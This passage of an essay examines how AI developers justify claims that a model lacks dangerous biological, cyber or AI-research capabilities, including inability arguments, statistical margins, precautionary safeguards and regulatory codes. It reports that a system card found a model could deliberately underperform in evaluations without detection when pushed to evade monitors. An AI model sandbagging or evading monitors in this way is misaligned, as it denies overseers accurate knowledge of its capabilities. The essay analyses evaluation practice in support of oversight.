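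Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more benefit in a new trial, but it doesn't measure that benefit. The 29 people who planned correctly may have been more capable in other ways, so their results don't show how the rest would have done with better advice. The internet group might also plan better with more time or practice, and uplift depends on the difference between the groups.

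Practical skill was still an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. How much protection this offers is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on it, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results give some support to this argument, as 55% of the internet group taught themselves that task within eight weeks. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, which is evidence against it.

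The trial may also have tested the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but they admitted only people with very little experience, so their trial was unlikely to detect such a difference. However, there are far more novices than trained biologists, so even a small benefit to novices could matter. Righetti wants trials with experts to begin soon, but expects them to be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

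The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Other conditions, such as the eight-week limit and a ban on asking other people for help, made it harder. All of these conditions applied to both groups, so their effect on the success rates is clearer than their effect on the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

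Even a trial that passed a non-inferiority test would support a claim only about the models it used. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so developers can't repeat it for every release. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run in between. A new model might still help more than the last trial suggested. Righetti considers this risk tolerable only if the developer can tighten the model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once anyone can download its weights.

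## How do AI developers decide that a capability has been ruled out?

Developers decide mainly by expert judgement, using test results that they seldom compare with a margin fixed in advance. Since 2025, the largest developers have often responded to uncertainty by treating a model as if it had the dangerous capability and adding safeguards, so they don't have to show that the capability is absent. But they still claim that some of their models fall short of a higher, more dangerous level of capability.

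### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are meant to maintain them from the start of development until they decommission the system.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for an AI model, using an "inability argument": the risk is acceptable because the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch is only an illustration, and its writers don't claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works the argument out for cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attack could cause harm, derives "proxy tasks" that stand in for parts of a real attack, decides how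 to test the model on them, and connects the results to the main claim. The argument has four premises:

1. The tests cover the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The evaluators got the model to show its full ability, or at least as much of it as an attacker could.
3. The model scored below the threshold.
4. The threshold lies below the level at which the model would be dangerous.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is 66% (0.9^4). Collecting more test data helps only with the third premise, and raising its probability from 90% to 99.9% raises the chance that all four are true to just 73%. If a premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

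Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify such assumptions, and that many can't currently be justified well.

The first premise is hard to justify because nobody can list every route to a catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that later gains abilities by using other, newer models as tools. One reply is that developers don't need a full list if every route depends on overcoming the same barrier. Anthropic uses this reasoning in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It assumes that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to developing such weapons, so the threshold is based on whether the model can replace that expertise. One set of tests can then cover many possible weapons, but the tests may miss the danger if another barrier matters more.

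Barnett and Thiergart's later claim that evaluations can't set upper bounds on capability applies to the second premise. In a 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI writes that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That setting controls how much the model reasons before answering. Better tools could still raise the score, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, and so could further training. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this in evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors.

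Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers, and this is the best reply to their argument. Developers could also set the threshold low enough to allow for later improvements in elicitation. But Naptime raised the single-attempt success rate about fourteenfold, and few capable models would fall below a threshold that allowed for a gain that large.

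Upper bounds and equivalence tests address the third premise directly, although many published evaluations are too small to support it.

The fourth premise can fail if the developer chooses a bad threshold. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies do. Anthropic records even "low concern" only if the model meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, using at least one method. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. A model that did so for nine would still be below "low concern", although an attacker needs only one. This threshold matters little in practice, because Anthropic doubts that the grades reflect whether a design would work and plans to drop the test.

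A warning level set below the dangerous one can help with this premise. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels, at which it considers a model to pose a heightened risk of severe harm without more safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of AI companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The gap between the two works like a margin if it is wide enough to cover test errors.

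Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to stop development if evaluations show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions. They think many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so this rule could stop much current work. Developers have chosen to add safeguards instead.

### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

Before 2025, Anthropic could use low test results to rule out the need for its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. In May 2025, it activated them for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It was still uncertain whether the model had done so, as gentic.news also reports.

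OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It rated the system "High" in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, which is the threshold for that rating. OpenAI then treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

The same thing happened with cyberattacks in 2026. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Then OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

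- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra does meet the Critical threshold. In this case the precaution came before this finding, which gives some support for acting early.

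Anthropic's February 2026 policy also puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model showed a large increase in capabilities, so Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive security work.

### How far the burden of proof has moved

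Under precautionary classification, a developer adds safeguards to a model if it can't rule out a dangerous capability. This reverses the burden of proof, as an equivalence test does. Under the older practice, the developer assumed that a model was harmless unless tests showed otherwise, so a weak test made it easier to release the model without extra safeguards. Under precautionary classification, a weak test makes such a release harder because it can't rule out the capability.

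Unlike equivalence tests, developers' thresholds usually have no numerical margin and no limit on how often evaluators wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Anthropic's first biology threshold, CB-1, applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Two careful evaluators could disagree about what counts as significant help, with no calculation to settle the disagreement.

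A failed equivalence test leaves open whether the model has the dangerous capability, and people can misread a precautionary rating as a finding that it does. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, without finding that the agent could help novices make weapons. When developers can't rule out a danger, they normally add safeguards and release the model anyway, so safety then depends on whether those safeguards work.

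Developers don't always apply the reversed burden of proof at the highest thresholds. gentic.news argues that a framework with only a final threshold is biased towards the verdict "not crossed", and recommends adding intermediate warning levels. Anthropic partly makes up for this by acting before a threshold is reached. It judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach its second biology threshold, CB-2, but still restricted access to the model's more advanced biology capabilities.

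Anthropic's reasoning in one case shows how much the burden of proof matters. The company tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range associated with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but if the developer has to rule the danger out, an inconclusive result does not do that.

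### Biology in the latest system cards

CB-2 applies to a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists in a well-resourced team developing a new weapon. Anthropic concludes "with some uncertainty" in its September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold. It cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

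Experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biology experts' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

Three chemistry experts are too few to establish much. If they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would give the model a 4 would be 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Their ratings ranged from 0 to about 3, which also suggests that the rating depends heavily on who does the testing and how well they use the model.

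In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic infers that the model largely closes the gap in expertise for this task. Five teams are far too few to show equivalence, and because no team worked without the model, the exercise can't show how much of the result was due to AI.

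Most of the automated tests gave evidence against a claim of inability. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with 0.22 for experts. These tests concern known weapons, and Anthropic already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic doesn't need the tests to show that the model lacks them.

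Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test and claims that the new version "maintains parity" with the old one, which is an equivalence claim. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful and may well be right, but it gives no margin in that discussion for readers to check the claim against.

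Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. The system card again puts it below CB-2, and the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the evidence at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic ran two planning exercises with 16 participants each. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, participants had 16 hours, or two working days, to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's verdict. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have led to the opposite one.

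### Cyberattack and AI research

The table compares the November 2026 verdicts on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Anthropic evidence comes from Mowshowitz's account, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings.

| Area | Mythos 5.2: verdict | Some of the evidence | Can the result be compared with the threshold? | GPT-6.2 Astra: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
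| Biology | Below CB-2 | 32 participants in two exercises | No, the threshold isn't a number | High |
| Cyberattack | Below Tier 2 | 341 of 869 tasks solved on ExploitGym | No, the threshold isn't a number | Critical |
| AI research | Below the threshold | Estimated 1.88-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) | Yes, a twofold speed-up | High |

For cyberattacks, the main problem is what the tests measure rather than the amount of data. If the 869 ExploitGym tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval for the model's success rate would be about 36% to 43%, which is fairly precise. Help Net Security reports that the model also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in another test. But to reach Anthropic's Tier 2, a model must run cyber operations "completely and autonomously", develop new attack methods and adapt to stay inside a system. Neither success rate shows how close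 the model is to doing that, and running more of the same tasks wouldn't help.

This threshold sounds similar to OpenAI's Critical level, yet one company says its model has crossed its threshold and the other says its model hasn't. The models may differ, or the companies may have set their thresholds at different levels. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a shared test and a stated pass mark.

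Automated AI research is the only area in the table with a numerical threshold, so it allows a proper test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because it had not observed a sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress due to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. To rule out a doubling, the upper end of the 90% interval for the speed-up has to be below 2, but the interval in the table implies an upper end of about 2.2. Mowshowitz adds that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave a speed-up of 2 or more, when a test with a 5% error rate would allow about five. With the same uncertainty, the estimated speed-up would have to be about 1.7 or lower to rule out a doubling.

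Mowshowitz is therefore right that these figures don't rule out a doubling, but they also don't show that AI has caused one. Progress can speed up for other reasons, such as more computing power, and only the part due to AI counts toward the threshold. METR, which tested an early version of the model, thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain.

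The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to its filing for a share offering that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company "observes or expects" the speed-up, and Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. This is sensible, because developers may not recognise the speed-up until it has passed the threshold. But it also means that the verdict on Mythos 5.2 was little evidence of whether the company was about to meet the threshold.

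Given its ratings, OpenAI has fewer negative claims to defend. One is that GPT-6.2 Astra does not reach the Critical level in biology. Mowshowitz reports that the model scored slightly lower on the tests for the High level and made small gains on the tests for the Critical level. Mowshowitz doubts that it deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident. OpenAI also judged that GPT-6.2 Sol, a related model, does not reach High in AI self-improvement.

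### When safeguards replace inability

A developer that stops claiming its model lacks a dangerous capability has to make claims about its safeguards instead, and these are often negative findings too. Claude Fable is the same model as Claude Mythos, but with stronger safeguards that let Anthropic offer it to everyone. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, an especially dangerous way around the safeguards. The strength of that finding depends on how hard the testers tried to find one, as it does when they test for a dangerous capability.

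According to Help Net Security, Anthropic loosened the safeguards for Fable 5.2 so that they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and said that they were as robust as before. The claim about robustness is a non-inferiority claim. If attacks get past the old safeguards 1% of the time, the largest acceptable increase is 1 percentage point, and the two versions are equally robust, Anthropic would need about 1,220 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is within that limit. It would also need attacks like those real attackers use, because a drop in blocked harmless requests doesn't measure how many harmful ones get through.

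### What official rules ask for

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign up have to define levels of risk in advance and leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, among other things. Developers choose the size of the margin, so the code doesn't supply the number needed for an equivalence test.

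The code also lets a developer rely on a comparison with an earlier model. A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than those of a suitable reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for.

This is in effect a non-inferiority claim, but the wording doesn't say how to test it. If "margin of error" means the random error in the scores, a benchmark with fewer questions has a larger margin and is easier to pass. TOFU makes the same mistake with unlearning. The word "negligible" should prevent the worst abuses, but regulators could remove the ambiguity by requiring the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference to be below a stated number of points.

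Developers already use comparisons between models to argue that risk is low. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk partly because it was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. An overall comparison can hide a difference in one dangerous skill. On the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored 3 points higher than Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. A similar argument about biology would have needed an equivalence margin for that test.

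Small increases can also add up. If each model may be up to 3 points worse than the last, the fifth successor could be almost 15 points worse than the original and still pass every comparison. Mowshowitz similarly worries about Anthropic's habit of presenting each new model's alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment, because the company can dismiss each change as minor. Developers can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

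California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use, but it doesn't set the thresholds or an acceptable error rate. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code.

### What a sound negative report would contain

A reader should be able to check every premise of the inability argument from the report. This requires:

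- the exact claim, the threshold, and why a model just below the threshold would be acceptable
- the results that would have led to the opposite verdict, which the developer should write down before testing
- the version of the model, its tools and training, and the time, money and expertise that went into elicitation
- the number of attempts, successes and refusals for each task, with an upper bound or an interval to compare with the margin
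- results from the same procedure on positive controls and on models that lack the capability
- the number of experts behind each judgement, how the developer chose them, and every rating they gave
- the changes that would make the claim out of date, such as better tools, further training or a leak of the weights.

An independent reviewer should also check the report. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or the institution has an incentive to reach a particular answer. All three apply to a developer that wants to release a model. Some independent assessment already happens. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The reviewer has to judge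 whether the evidence supports the claim, as well as whether the documents are complete.

In an invented example, a developer claims that skilled users with 40 hours and standard tools would succeed at a certain attack less than 5% of the time with its model. It runs 59 separate campaigns on a version without safety training, and all of them fail, so the upper bound on the success rate is just under 5% with 95% confidence. The same procedure succeeds in all 29 campaigns on positive controls, which puts its detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence. The 88 campaigns take 3,520 hours of skilled work, nearly two years for one person. If the developer can't do that much work, it can accept a threshold of 10%, which takes 29 campaigns on the tested model instead of 59, or report that it hasn't ruled the capability out and rely on safeguards.
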